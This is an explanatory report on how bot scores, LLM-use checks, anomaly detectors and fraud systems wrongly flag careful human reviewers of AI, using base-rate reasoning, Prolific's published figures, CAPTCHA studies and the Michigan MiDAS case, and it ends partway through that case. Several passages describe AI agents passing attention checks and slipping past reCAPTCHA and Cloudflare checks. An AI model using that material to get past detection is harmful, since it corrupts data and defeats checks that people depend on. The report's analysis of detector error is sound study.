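# How anti-bot and anomaly detection systems misclassify careful human oversight work

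## What are these systems, and why do accurate ones still flag honest people?

Oversight work is the human checking of AI systems and their output. People who do it rate chatbot answers, audit deployed models for errors, moderate content, and approve or refuse the actions an AI agent proposes. Some do red-teaming, which means deliberately provoking a system to misbehave to find its faults. Companies call the people they pay to label data or rate model answers "annotators", "raters" or "data workers". "Reviewer" is a broader term for anyone who does oversight work.

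Much of this work is done in a browser, often on platforms where clients never meet the workers, which makes cheating easier. Scripts can fill in forms, one person can run several accounts, and an annotator can paste in a chatbot's answer when the client wanted a human judgement. Clients and platforms therefore use software to detect cheating, and four kinds of it matter for oversight.

A bot check estimates whether a human is present. It may set a puzzle, such as a CAPTCHA, or compute a bot score, which uses device, network and behaviour signals to estimate how likely a session is to be automated. Fraud and anomaly detectors work on accounts and patterns of use. An anomaly detector learns what is usual and flags departures from it. An annotator filter is a rule or model that drops annotators it rates as unreliable, often because they disagree with others. Productivity metrics measure output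 and activity, such as tasks per hour, keystrokes, or time spent compared with the average estimated time (AET), which is how long a contractor expects a rating task to take. The AET can serve as a target and sometimes as a limit on pay.

These systems make two kinds of error. The first is misidentification, as when a bot check classifies a careful reader as a script. Someone could in principle show that the classification is wrong. The second is mismeasurement, as when a time tracker logs twenty minutes of reading as twenty minutes of idleness. This happens every time the person reads, even though the tracker has identified them correctly. The low base rate of what these systems are meant to detect explains much of the first kind of error but none of the second.

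No one seems to have published a false-positive rate for oversight workers. The most complete public figures come from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies and AI data tasks, and they cover survey-style answers. The theory comes from computer security. Both apply to oversight work by analogy, and the analogy fits some cases better than others.

### One flag, from signal to appeal

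Prolific's clients can switch on an LLM check to catch people who answer free-text questions with a large language model such as ChatGPT. The check uses 15 behaviours, and *Introducing authenticity checks* (Haycraft Mee, 2026) gives copy-pasting and tab-switching as examples. An annotator explaining in a text box why a chatbot's answer is wrong might do both if she doubts a date, finds the right one in another tab and pastes it in.

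These detectors typically turn their signals into a score and compare it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cheats but also more honest people. Prolific keeps its thresholds and full list of signals secret because, according to its *Methodological Justification Pack*, publishing them would make the checks easier to get around.

The client then sees a rating of High, Mixed or Low authenticity. Prolific's guidance to clients, *What to do with flagged responses?*, recommends approving High responses, reviewing Mixed ones case by case, and rejecting Low ones after a brief manual check. Rejection withholds the worker's pay and goes on their record, and a worker with too many rejections loses access to the platform. When a client has a suspicion but no concrete evidence, the guidance recommends paying the worker and leaving the answer out of the analysis.

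Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* describes a warning to workers after a flag and a temporary restriction after repeated flags. Support staff cannot lift or shorten the restriction. If a client rejects a submission, the worker can ask the client to review it again and then open a formal dispute. Prolific says it never puts an account on hold over these flags until a staff member has reviewed the case in depth.

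The annotator with the date is at a disadvantage even before she appeals, because the check records how she produced her answer and ignores what she wrote. Getting the date right cannot count in her favour. In an earlier guide for clients, *What is an authenticity check?*, Prolific tells them not to use the check where people must research something or consult documents, and Haycraft Mee concedes that it "will unfairly flag responses" in such tasks. Annotators are therefore protected only if the client notices that a task needs research. Checking a chatbot's facts nearly always does, whether or not the instructions mention it. Prolific offers the LLM check inside AI Task Builder, its tool for AI data work, so a case like the annotator's could well occur, though nobody has reported how often this happens.

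Working slowly is less risky in itself, at least on Prolific. The platform's *Who should I reject?* allows clients to reject a submission for its speed only when it is exceptionally fast, meaning its completion time is three standard deviations below the mean. A reviewer who takes twice as long as everyone else does not break that rule, though contractors that work with time targets may treat the same reviewer quite differently.

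### Why precision falls when cheating is rare

We need four terms to describe how good a detector is. A false positive is an honest person or genuine piece of work that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are bots, fraud or spam. The base rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are bots, fraud or spam.

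It is easy to run the false-positive rate and precision together. A false-positive rate of 0.6% means that the detector flags six in every thousand honest submissions. It does not mean that 99.4% of flags are right. To get from one to the other, write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate (the share of cheats that the detector catches, also called recall) and f for the false-positive rate. Of all submissions, a share b × d are cheats that the detector flags, and a share (1 − b) × f are honest submissions that it flags. Nothing else gets a flag, so

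precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

which is Bayes' rule for this case. Now put 10,000 submissions through a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.6%, and make it perfect in the other direction, so that it never misses a cheat.

| Base rate | Cheating submissions, all flagged | Honest submissions | Honest submissions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 3,100 | 6,900 | about 41 | 98.7% |
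| 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 | 54 | 95% |
| 1% | 100 | 9,900 | about 59 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 | about 60 | 14% |

The number of wrong flags barely changes from the top of the table to the bottom, but the number of correct flags falls from 3,100 to 10, so precision falls too. The software is the same in every row and flags honest people at the same rate. If the detector also misses some cheats, precision drops a little further. With Prolific's published detection rate of 78.9%, precision is about 57% at a base rate of 1% and 12% at a base rate of 0.1%.

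Overall accuracy, the share of all cases a detector classifies correctly, does not reveal the problem. If only 0.1% of cases should be flagged, a program that never flags anyone is 99.9% accurate.

Computer security researchers met this difficulty early. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records has a precision of only 66%. Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers precision only to about 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system far more than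 the ability to recognise attacks does.

Axelsson's installation was hypothetical and the base rate was an assumption, but the formula applies to any kind of record. Axelsson worried that a security officer who hears too many false alarms would stop responding to any of them. On a labour platform, by contrast, a client who rejects a flagged submission saves the fee and learns little that would make them distrust the alarm.

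### What Prolific's published figures imply

Prolific reports 98.7% precision and a 0.6% false-positive rate for its LLM check. If the check caught every AI-written answer, the formula implies that at least 31% of the answers in the test were AI-written (the top row of the table). The data-quality page of Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* gives a detection rate of 78.9%, which raises that share to about 37%.

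It is reasonable to test a detector on a sample with many cheats, because a test needs enough of them to measure anything. But precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common cheats are in the sample as well as on the detector. Clients read on the same page that a flag "is correct 98.7% of the time", which holds only if their participants cheat about as often as those in the test set.

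The page also gives an overall accuracy of 88.4%, which is inconsistent with its other figures. If 37% of the test answers were AI-written, accuracy would be about 92%. For the published detection and false-positive rates to produce 88.4%, about 54% of the answers would have to be AI-written, and precision would then exceed 99%. Rounding does not explain the difference. The figures may come from different test sets, or some may count answers and others whole submissions. An older version of Prolific's help page for participants added to the confusion by calling the 98.7% "accuracy".

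### How common the cheating is

Which row of the table applies depends on what the detector is designed to find. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) insist on distinguishing among people who use a language model to help with their answers, autonomous agents that complete a survey once someone gives them a link, and agents that maintain an identity inside a managed panel with no human involved. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the argument. The distinction is still sound, and it matters here because Prolific sells two checks. The 98.7% and 0.6% figures are for the LLM check, which looks for AI-assisted humans. A separate bot check looks for agents.

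AI agents seem to be rare. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's open marketplace for small tasks, their software detected agents in 11–16% of cases, though even these looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models. On every other platform the figure was 1% or lower. Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, similarly puts AI agents at less than 0.1% of traffic at CloudResearch, a competing platform. At that frequency, a detector with a 0.6% false-positive rate would flag more people than agents.

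Prolific's bot check should do much better than 0.6%, though the evidence needs careful interpretation. Gordon and colleagues relied on that check in a study that Prolific paid for. In validation, the check caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by humans, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. But zero errors in 124 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%, at 95% confidence, and a rate of 1% could have produced every detection outside Mechanical Turk even if no agents were present there. Sean Westwood, the Dartmouth political scientist who showed in 2025 that agents can pass survey checks, told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

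Haycraft Mee reports that the bot check has now processed more than a million submissions and flagged 0.04% of them. Even if every flag were wrong, the average false-positive rate among Prolific's participants would be only about 0.04%, far lower than a test on 124 people could establish. These figures don't show what share of the flags are correct, though. If one submission in 10,000 really came from an agent, three quarters of the flags would be wrong.

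*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports higher figures, with between 6% and 41% of respondents failing its detection tests, depending on the platform. When researchers tested humans in person, 2.4% failed. If humans online failed at the same rate, nearly four in ten failures on the platform with the lowest failure rate would be honest humans, compared with about one in thirty on the platform with the highest. The real share of humans is probably higher, since people pay less attention at home than in a laboratory. In *Searching for survey bots*, a report from the survey company Conjointly, Gasior (2026) gave 200 respondents visual puzzles that people usually pass and AI models usually fail, then used Bayes' rule to compute each respondent's chance of being a bot. The method flagged 8 suspects when Gasior assumed a 5% base rate of bots, and 16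 when the assumed rate was 25%. Many of the suspects had rushed, and they used a wide variety of devices, so Gasior thought most were inattentive people.

AI-assisted answering is more common, so a flag from the LLM check is more likely to be correct. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants and concluded that about 9% had submitted answers consistent with AI help or some other outside source. At that base rate, Prolific's published error rates imply that about 93% of flags would be correct. The base rate differs greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, estimated AI use at under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, though they had no ground truth for checking these estimates.

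Prolific's own estimate is far lower, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's 0.6% error rate. In its January 2026 audit, Prolific found that 0.8% of responses were flagged for AI-generated content. If the check wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest responses, as it did in testing, about three in four of those flags were wrong. Prolific's data-quality page reports the result of a January 2026 audit as fewer than 0.1% of participants. At a 0.6% error rate, false flags on honest people alone would exceed that figure. Either the check makes fewer errors in actual use than it did in testing, or the audit counted something other than raw flags, such as cases that staff had confirmed. Prolific does not explain which.

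### Unusual does not mean malicious

The false-positive rate has so far been a single number, but honest people do not all run the same risk of being flagged, particularly by anomaly detectors. Axelsson describes anomaly detection as the strategy of treating everything unusual as suspect. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explain a weakness in this strategy in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on machine learning in network security. A learning system is good at finding more of what it has already seen, but an anomaly detector has the harder task of recognising an attack by its absence from examples of normal traffic. This works only if the examples cover nearly all the harmless traffic that will ever occur. In real networks they do not, because harmless traffic varies far more than people expect. The detector can identify an event as rare, but that does not establish whether it is an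 attack. Sommer and Paxson called this distance between rare events and attacks a semantic gap.

A careful reviewer can easily fall into that gap. An auditor sends a model hundreds of near-identical questions to see whether changing one word changes the answer. A red-teamer asks for things no ordinary customer asks for. Few of a platform's users do either, so a model of normal use will have few examples of such work.

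Ordinary testing tends to miss the problem. Axelsson noticed that a large American evaluation had apparently tested intrusion detectors on new attacks but left the background traffic unchanged, and he suspected that the low false-alarm rates would not hold in new but harmless situations. The same doubt applies to survey checks. In February 2026, *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) compared several detection methods on 125 humans and on five AI agents that each took the survey 25 times. To make sure the humans were genuine, Gordon chose them from the participants with the highest approval ratings. This is sensible for measuring how well a method catches agents, but it means that the honest people in the test were those whom clients had already found unobjectionable.

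Even among them, some methods were often wrong. The last two columns below show the formula's results using the published rates, first for the test's even split of humans and agents and then for a population that is 1% agents.

| Method | Agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 96% | 19% |
| reCAPTCHA score, threshold 0.9 | 96% | 7% | 93% | 12% |
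| Visual-illusion puzzles | 100% | 29% | 78% | 3% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% | 70% | 2% |

Prolific's own bot check made no errors in this comparison. For the other checks, the last two columns show how a test can look accurate even when most of the respondents it flags are people. Gordon also found that mouse-movement thresholds probably need to be reset for each survey, since a shorter survey contains fewer clicks. A threshold that suits quick multiple-choice questions may not suit a page that someone has to read twice.

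### What repetition does

An annotator may pass through the same check hundreds of times. If each check has a 0.6% chance of flagging an honest person, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through 200 checks without a flag is 0.994^200, or about 30%. About 70% of honest workers would therefore get at least one flag, and about 34% would get two or more, which matters on a platform that restricts people after repeated flags.

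The most favorable assumption is that errors are independent, but they may instead follow stable habits, such as using a screen reader or an unusual keyboard, or checking sources in another tab. (Prolific names accessibility tools as an innocent cause of a Mixed result on the bot check.) Suppose 20 of 1,000 honest workers have a habit that draws a flag on 30% of checks, and the other 980 are never flagged. The average false-positive rate is still 0.6%, and over 200 checks each, the group still receives about 1,200 wrong flags. The 20 workers receive all of them, around 60 each, but the published average doesn't show this concentration.

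Real workforces presumably fall between these extremes. Prolific does not publish how its errors are distributed across people, so outsiders cannot tell where its participants fall.

Habits also undermine the natural remedy of waiting for a second flag before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm is costly when hackers are rare and that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it analyses policies of waiting before responding. Waiting works very well if errors are independent. At a base rate of 0.1%, with a detector that always catches cheats, one flag means a 14% chance that the account is cheating, and a second flag raises that to 97%. When the 20 workers with the unlucky habit are included, two flags mean only about a 36% chance, because the second flag has mostly detected the same habit again. A rule that punishes repeat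 flags treats that repetition as new evidence of cheating.

Few of these flags necessarily lead to lost pay. Clients rejected 0.5% of all submissions on Prolific in 2025, for all reasons combined, so wrongful rejections over authenticity checks must be rarer than that on average, though the rate could be higher in some studies.

### Where to set the threshold, and who pays

How sure should an operator be before acting on a flag? Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard principle, which is to choose whichever decision has the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a case is abuse, C_FP the cost of flagging an honest person and C_FN the cost of letting a cheat through, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not flagging has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper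 choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In a hypothetical case, a wrongly flagged annotator costs the operator $5 in support time and a missed cheat costs $20 in bad data. Under the rule, the operator should act on a flag whenever the probability of abuse exceeds 5/25, or 20%. In the earlier example with a base rate of 1%, a flag was right 63% of the time, so the operator should act on it. At a base rate of 0.1%, a flag was right 14% of the time, so the operator should not act, even though a missed cheat costs four times as much as a wrong flag.

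A wrong flag also costs other people. The annotator loses pay and perhaps an account, and whoever was relying on the review does not get it. If those losses come to another 75 dollars, the full cost of a wrong flag is 80 dollars and the threshold becomes 80/100, or 80%. The flag that was right 63% of the time no longer justifies action. The operator calculated its lower threshold correctly, but counted only its own costs.

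The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what follows it. Asking someone to confirm an answer takes a minute, while withholding pay does much more harm, so it is reasonable to set different thresholds for different actions using the same detector. Prolific's High, Mixed and Low bands are a rough version of this. Prolific also advises excluding doubtful answers instead of rejecting them. This spares the worker, but the client still loses the answer, and that loss is the main harm when the answer was an unusual but correct report of a fault.

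Contracts can change who bears the costs. Haycraft Mee describes a guarantee under which Prolific refunds a client who runs the bot check double the money for each participant the check marks as low-authenticity. Each flag costs Prolific money whether or not it is correct, so the company has a reason to keep flags few, but the client has no financial reason to question one.

Lost oversight is the hardest of these harms to include in the formula. When the software shuts out a reviewer, a fault in an AI system goes unreported, and the operator who set the threshold has no record of it. When a cheat slips through, by contrast, somebody may eventually find the bad data.

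## Do CAPTCHAs and bot scores penalize slow or unusual human behaviour?

Slowness alone does not seem to make a person look like a bot, and in some detectors it counts in the person's favour. Unusual circumstances are riskier, because sharing a network address with hundreds of strangers, using a rare browser or working without a mouse can make an honest person resemble a bot. The evidence comes from students, survey participants and ordinary web traffic, not from oversight workers. The closest match is an experiment on Mechanical Turk, where data labelling is a common job.

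### From puzzles to scores

A CAPTCHA interrupts the visitor with a task, such as copying distorted letters, picking out pictures that match a description, or sliding a puzzle piece into place. The visitor knows the site is testing her, and she can usually try again if she fails. With a background bot score, a script collects signals while she works, without requiring her to do anything extra, and the site's operator chooses what happens to people who score badly. A reviewer with a poor score may notice only an extra login step or a page that will not load, with no hint of the cause.

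Google's reCAPTCHA, by far the most common service, has offered both. Version 2 shows a box to tick, analyses the visitor's behaviour, and presents a picture puzzle if the analysis does not clear the visitor. Google (2018) dropped the puzzle from version 3 and encouraged operators to combine its score with their own information, such as user profiles and transaction histories. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* documentation gives a scale from 0.0, very likely a bot, to 1.0, very likely a legitimate visitor, with a default threshold of 0.5. Gordon's test used a much stricter threshold of 0.9. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, rates each request from 1 to 99. In Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, 1 means almost certainly automated, 2 to 29 likely automated, and 30 or more likely human.

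These scores depend partly on the visitor's network address, which gets a bad reputation if it has sent spam or attacks. They also depend on the browser's technical details, including the headers it sends with each request and any traces of automation software. Cookies let the scores take a visitor's history into account. Cloudflare uses one to track her pattern of requests and smooth out her score, which reduces false positives.

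Movement has recently become more important in bot detection. In July 2026 Cloudflare launched Precursor, which collects behavioural signals continuously as visitors use a site, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Precursor*. *Cloudflare launches Precursor to spot bots in sessions* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists mouse movement, scrolling rhythm, typing cadence and clipboard activity among these signals, and Verdict adds how long the page stays visible. A reviewer who often leaves the page to check sources may well have an unusual record of clipboard use and page visibility.

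Some scores also depend on how other visitors behave. Cloudflare offers an optional anomaly detector that learns a baseline for each site. Requests it classes as automated get a score of 1, the same as requests that match a known malicious fingerprint. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* lists reasons that can accompany a reCAPTCHA score, including abnormally high traffic and behaviour "significantly different from expected patterns". Google's model learns from each site's real traffic, so its scores may shift during the first week, and a separate code marks sites with too little traffic for a good analysis. A rating tool with forty users could easily have too little traffic. If most of those users worked quickly, the baseline would also reflect their pace, and a slower user could stand out as unusual.

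### What the puzzles cost people

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, paid 1,400 Mechanical Turk workers to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Average solving times ranged from 3.6 seconds for a reCAPTCHA tick-box to 42.7 seconds for the slowest game-like puzzle. Participants took about 27% longer when the CAPTCHAs appeared while they were filling in account forms than when they had signed up just to solve CAPTCHAs. Older participants were slower, by 0.09 seconds for each year of age. The averages exclude the slowest 5% of times for each puzzle type, which the researchers discarded on the assumption that most of those participants had switched to another task.

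They then set their participants' accuracy beside the results that other researchers had published for automated solvers.

| CAPTCHA type | Human accuracy | Bot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 50–84% (73–93% ignoring capitals) | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 81% | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 71–81% | 98% |
| reCAPTCHA tick-box | 71–85% | 100% |

For distorted text, the human figures show how often participants agreed with each other, which the researchers used as a stand-in for accuracy, and much of the disagreement was over capital letters. The bots had also solved different puzzles, some of them years earlier, so the four-point gap on reCAPTCHA's pictures means little. Still, the bots did better than humans on every type of CAPTCHA that had figures for both.

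The tick-box row is the most relevant to false positives. Its 71–85% appears to be the share of participants whom Google's risk analysis cleared on the tick alone, because ticking a box takes no skill and Searles and colleagues give the same two percentages for people who saw only the box. The other participants, 15% under the setting "easiest for users" and 29% under "most secure", also got a picture puzzle. If all the participants were human, as the researchers had fair reason to believe, these are the shares of honest people whom the analysis failed to clear.

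Some of those participants may have been scripts, since Gordon and colleagues later detected many agents on Mechanical Turk. The penalty was also mild, as a picture puzzle took people 15 to 26 seconds on average. Google does not tell site operators which visitors got picture puzzles, so the researchers could not check whether those people were slower than the others or used different browsers or networks.

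Two of the same researchers then studied reCAPTCHA version 2 on people who had not volunteered to solve CAPTCHAs. In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) added it to the account-creation and password-recovery pages of a computing school at the University of California, Irvine, and recorded more than 3,600 users over 13 months in 2022 and 2023. Users had to log in to the campus network first, so the researchers could be confident they were real people. First attempts at the tick-box took 35% longer than tenth attempts. In a follow-up survey, 40% found the picture version annoying, compared with fewer than 10% for the tick-box alone. An annotator who meets the same check every day would presumably speed up too, although students at a computing school are an unusually favourable sample.

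It is normal to fail a CAPTCHA occasionally. In *User Perception of CAPTCHAs*, Reddy and Cheng (2024) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and computer science students, and only 28% said they always passed on the first try. Respondents blamed their failures on blurred pictures, characters that look alike, and their own haste or inattention. Some people also abandon tasks that include CAPTCHAs. In a follow-up experiment by the Mechanical Turk researchers, 174 of the 574 people who started a paid task with CAPTCHAs did not finish it, though some may have had other reasons.

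These studies are now dated. The bots in the table were mostly programs built to solve one kind of puzzle, whereas current AI agents can operate an ordinary browser, read the page and fill in the form. Passing a puzzle is therefore much weaker evidence that a user is human than it used to be. Operators now rely more on behaviour as a result, so it matters what a careful reader's behaviour looks like.

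### Does slowness look automated?

Older bots were easy to spot because they acted too fast, and some AI agents still do. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website that records typing, scrolling and pointer movement, then had seven AI agents and 56 students use it to book a flight, shop and post in a forum. The agents that typed key by key averaged less than a hundredth of a second between keys. The students typed far more slowly and far less regularly. They also moved the mouse continuously, whereas the agents produced pointer events only when they clicked. A model trained on these differences identified the agents and the students almost perfectly. By this measure, a slow, hesitant typist is less likely to be mistaken for an agent than a quick one, because slow, hesitant typing is even less like an agent's.

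However, the result depended heavily on the task. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, using behaviour alone, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details kept it above 0.93. The scores include cases where the model confused one agent with another, so they do not measure how many students it would have flagged. But a rating task with long stretches of reading and few clicks probably differs from shopping at least as much as booking a flight does, and a detector trained on ordinary websites may have had no examples of such a task in its training data.

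Other agents are slow. In 2026 Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, published an analysis of mouse recordings in which agents often paused for two to three seconds between events while the underlying model computed its next step. Their sessions contained few events, in which the pointer appeared, moved directly to its target and clicked. Human mouse movement wanders and backtracks more, as Akamai explains in an earlier instalment. The people Akamai's model misclassified as agents tended to be those who had opened a page, clicked one link and left.

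That describes some slow work, but not all of it. An annotator comparing two long answers may read for three minutes with her hand off the mouse and then click on the better one. Her mouse record would contain almost nothing except a direct movement to a button. Akamai's model did not yet use the time between events, and the company expects that adding the average and spread of those times would correct many of the current errors. The change might help this annotator, since a three-minute pause is very different from a three-second one. It might also hurt her, if the model learned that long gaps in general are typical of agents. The result would depend largely on whether the training data included people who were reading.

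The most direct test of timing comes from surveys. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents a survey about attitudes to AI that 3,242 people had already taken on Prolific. Each agent completed it 40 times, and the median time per agent ranged from 69 seconds to more than ten minutes. Six of the nine took longer than the five minutes or so that the human participants' pay was based on, so a rule against fast answers would have missed them. A rule against slow answers would have flagged thoughtful people and still missed the other three agents.

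Rilla and colleagues measured how far the average agent was from the average person on each kind of data. Response times and mouse or clipboard actions separated the two groups poorly, while free-text answers separated them well, with median distances of about 16 to 21 depending on the type of agent. But the measure exaggerates this contrast because it adds up differences across dimensions, and text has many more of them. It divides the difference between the two averages in each dimension by the standard deviation, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared results. A completion time has one dimension, whereas the researchers converted each text into 1,024 numbers representing its content. Distances of 16 to 21 therefore correspond to a typical difference of only 0.5 to 0.66 standard deviations per dimension. A group of forty people picked at random would score about 5 by chance.

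Text is still informative after this correction, because 16 is well above 5, but how much better it is than timing remains uncertain. A distance between averages is also weak evidence about individuals, and Rilla and colleagues give no failure rates for the 3,242 people. If the result holds up, it is good news for careful reviewers, because a check on what they write covers the part of the job they do well, which most bot checks leave out.

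None of these detectors treats slowness alone as evidence of automation, though Akamai's proposal to add timing comes closest to doing so. Companies keep much of their scoring secret, so a rule that penalizes slowness could exist, but the spread of completion times among agents suggests it would work badly.

### Networks, browsers and missing mouse movements

Bot detection can penalize honest people for their network, however they behave. Many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one public address, because IPv4 addresses, the older and still common type, have run out. This practice is called carrier-grade network address translation. Customers do not choose it and usually do not know about it.

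In *One IP address, many users* (2025), Giotsas and Fayed examined the effects of address sharing in Cloudflare's traffic. The bot scores seemed fair, since Cloudflare labelled a median of 4.8% of requests as bots for the shared addresses and 4.7% for the others. But site operators using Cloudflare imposed rate limits, which restrict an address that sends too many requests, three times as often on the shared addresses. Heavier bot traffic does not explain the difference, since the mean bot rate was lower on the shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%. The more likely explanation is that the limits apply to each address, and many people sharing an address send more requests than one person does.

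Giotsas and Fayed found that much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on this kind of sharing. AI companies and their contractors recruit many annotators in Kenya and the Philippines, so this is one of the more likely problems for people who do oversight work from home. They would also find it hard to diagnose. If an annotator's neighbour runs a scraper, she has done nothing herself that she could explain or change, and the rate limit may stop her work even when the bot score correctly rates her as human.

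Offices can create a similar problem. Cloudflare notes that a sudden series of requests from a company VPN, a private connection that sends employees' traffic out through a shared address, can closely resemble a bot's. Fifty annotators opening the same rating tool at nine o'clock would produce such a series. An auditor who uses a commercial VPN to see how a system responds in another country may also share an address with the service's other users. Tor, which hides users' locations by relaying their traffic through volunteers' computers, has a reputation for attracting extra CAPTCHAs. Searles and colleagues described the evidence for this as anecdotal, but still visited each of 200 popular websites over Tor as well as in an ordinary browser.

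Uncommon browsers and devices are another documented cause of false positives. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns customers that one of its bot-control rules can have a low false-positive rate worldwide and still "heavily impact specific devices or applications", which AWS may not have included in its testing. New browser versions and network equipment that alters traffic can also trigger a rule. A reviewer on a locked-down company computer, with a filter between the browser and the internet, may have both an unusual setup and altered traffic. These errors tend to repeat because she uses the same computer every day.

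Disability affects puzzle results and bot scores in different ways. Picture puzzles are hard or impossible for many people with visual impairments, and the audio alternatives are poor. Searles and colleagues list an earlier study by Bigham and Cavender in which blind participants averaged 50.9 seconds per CAPTCHA. The comparison figure for distorted text was 9.9 seconds, and participants solved only 39–43% of the audio versions. A blind reviewer who fails a puzzle at least knows about it and can complain.

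A background score removes the puzzle but may penalize people who navigate with a keyboard or a screen reader. Continuous mouse movement distinguished students from agents in the *FP-Agent* experiment, but these users' records may contain no pointer events, or only the isolated clicks that their software generates. They would probably get more false positives, though how many more is unknown. Prolific's mention of accessibility tools as an innocent cause of doubtful bot-check results also suggests this. Wang and colleagues do not mention assistive technology, and they acknowledge that 56 undergraduates cannot represent the full range of human behaviour. Keyboard users still type at a human speed and rhythm, which should count in their favour wherever a detector also uses typing.

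### Why operators keep checking

Web operators have good reason to screen for bots. According to Lagonsin, Cloudflare put automated traffic at about 57% of web traffic in July 2026, more than human traffic for the first time. Cloudflare sells bot detection, and much automated traffic is harmless, such as search engine crawlers and uptime monitors. But operators also face fake accounts, mass copying of their content and attempts to log in with stolen passwords, and people who are paid for answers on a platform have an obvious incentive to automate them.

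Older defences against automated survey responses have weakened. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, cite Sean Westwood's 2025 experiments, in which language models passed nearly all the attention checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Agents have also become cheaper to run. Of the nine that Rilla and colleagues tested, three ran on the researchers' own computer for only the price of electricity, and another cost about four cents per survey, while each human participant received £0.75. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove such fraud would be profitable on a large scale. Gordon and colleagues found that agents remain rare on most survey platforms, but an operator who waits for them to become common will have bad data by then.

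Current tools catch agents unevenly. At Google's default threshold, reCAPTCHA version 3 flagged two of Rilla and colleagues' nine agents on every run and never flagged three others. Cloudflare's check at the entrance to the survey stopped none of the nine, though it stopped a tenth agent during a pilot. These checks therefore burden honest people while letting many agents through. An operator can reasonably argue for improving the checks rather than removing them.

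One attempt at a better check is to watch the whole visit, which could favour slow reviewers. In the *FP-Agent* experiment, accuracy rose for about a minute when the model used both browser details and behaviour, and for about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. Someone who spends ten minutes on a task provides plenty of evidence, whereas the people Akamai's model misclassified left very soon after arriving. Google and Google Cloud also advise operators to respond to low scores in the background instead of blocking the visitor, for example by requiring a second login step or sending a comment to a moderator.

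Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Cloudflare's Precursor was making 206 million evaluations a day within weeks of its launch. They do not give a false-positive rate, but if the system wrongly flagged even one evaluation in 10,000, that could mean about 20,000 wrong flags a day.

Lee and Elmore also found that behaviour within a single visit often shifts from human to agent and back, such as when a shopper browses a store and then leaves the checkout to an automated assistant. They warn site owners not to block visits of this kind that they want. The same shifts would occur when someone supervises an AI agent in her own browser, reading each action it proposes and approving or refusing it. A detector would be correct to classify the agent's clicks as automated, but if the site responds by blocking the whole session, it also shuts out the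 person checking the agent.

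## What do fraud and account-abuse systems show about people wrongly flagged?

Fraud and account-abuse systems often flag honest people for ordinary behaviour, such as starting a job partway through a quarter or returning to an old account. The errors persist because the person accused usually has to discover the cause and find someone who can fix it. The evidence comes from benefit claimants, a software developer and owners of social media accounts, so it applies to oversight workers only by analogy. Unlike research on bot checks, it includes a government's case-by-case review of tens of thousands of its own flags.

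### How MiDAS produced fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify people who had claimed unemployment benefits dishonestly. Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) summarizes a ruling in a lawsuit brought by several claimants. They alleged that the software cross-checked records for discrepancies, including between the wages employers had reported and the weeks for which a person had claimed benefits.

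The wage figures covered whole quarters, but people claim benefits by the week, so MiDAS spread each person's wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Spread evenly, her wages come to $500 in every week, including the eight in which she earned nothing, so her truthful claims look false. The same thing happens to anyone who starts or stops work partway through a quarter, which is common among people who claim unemployment benefits.

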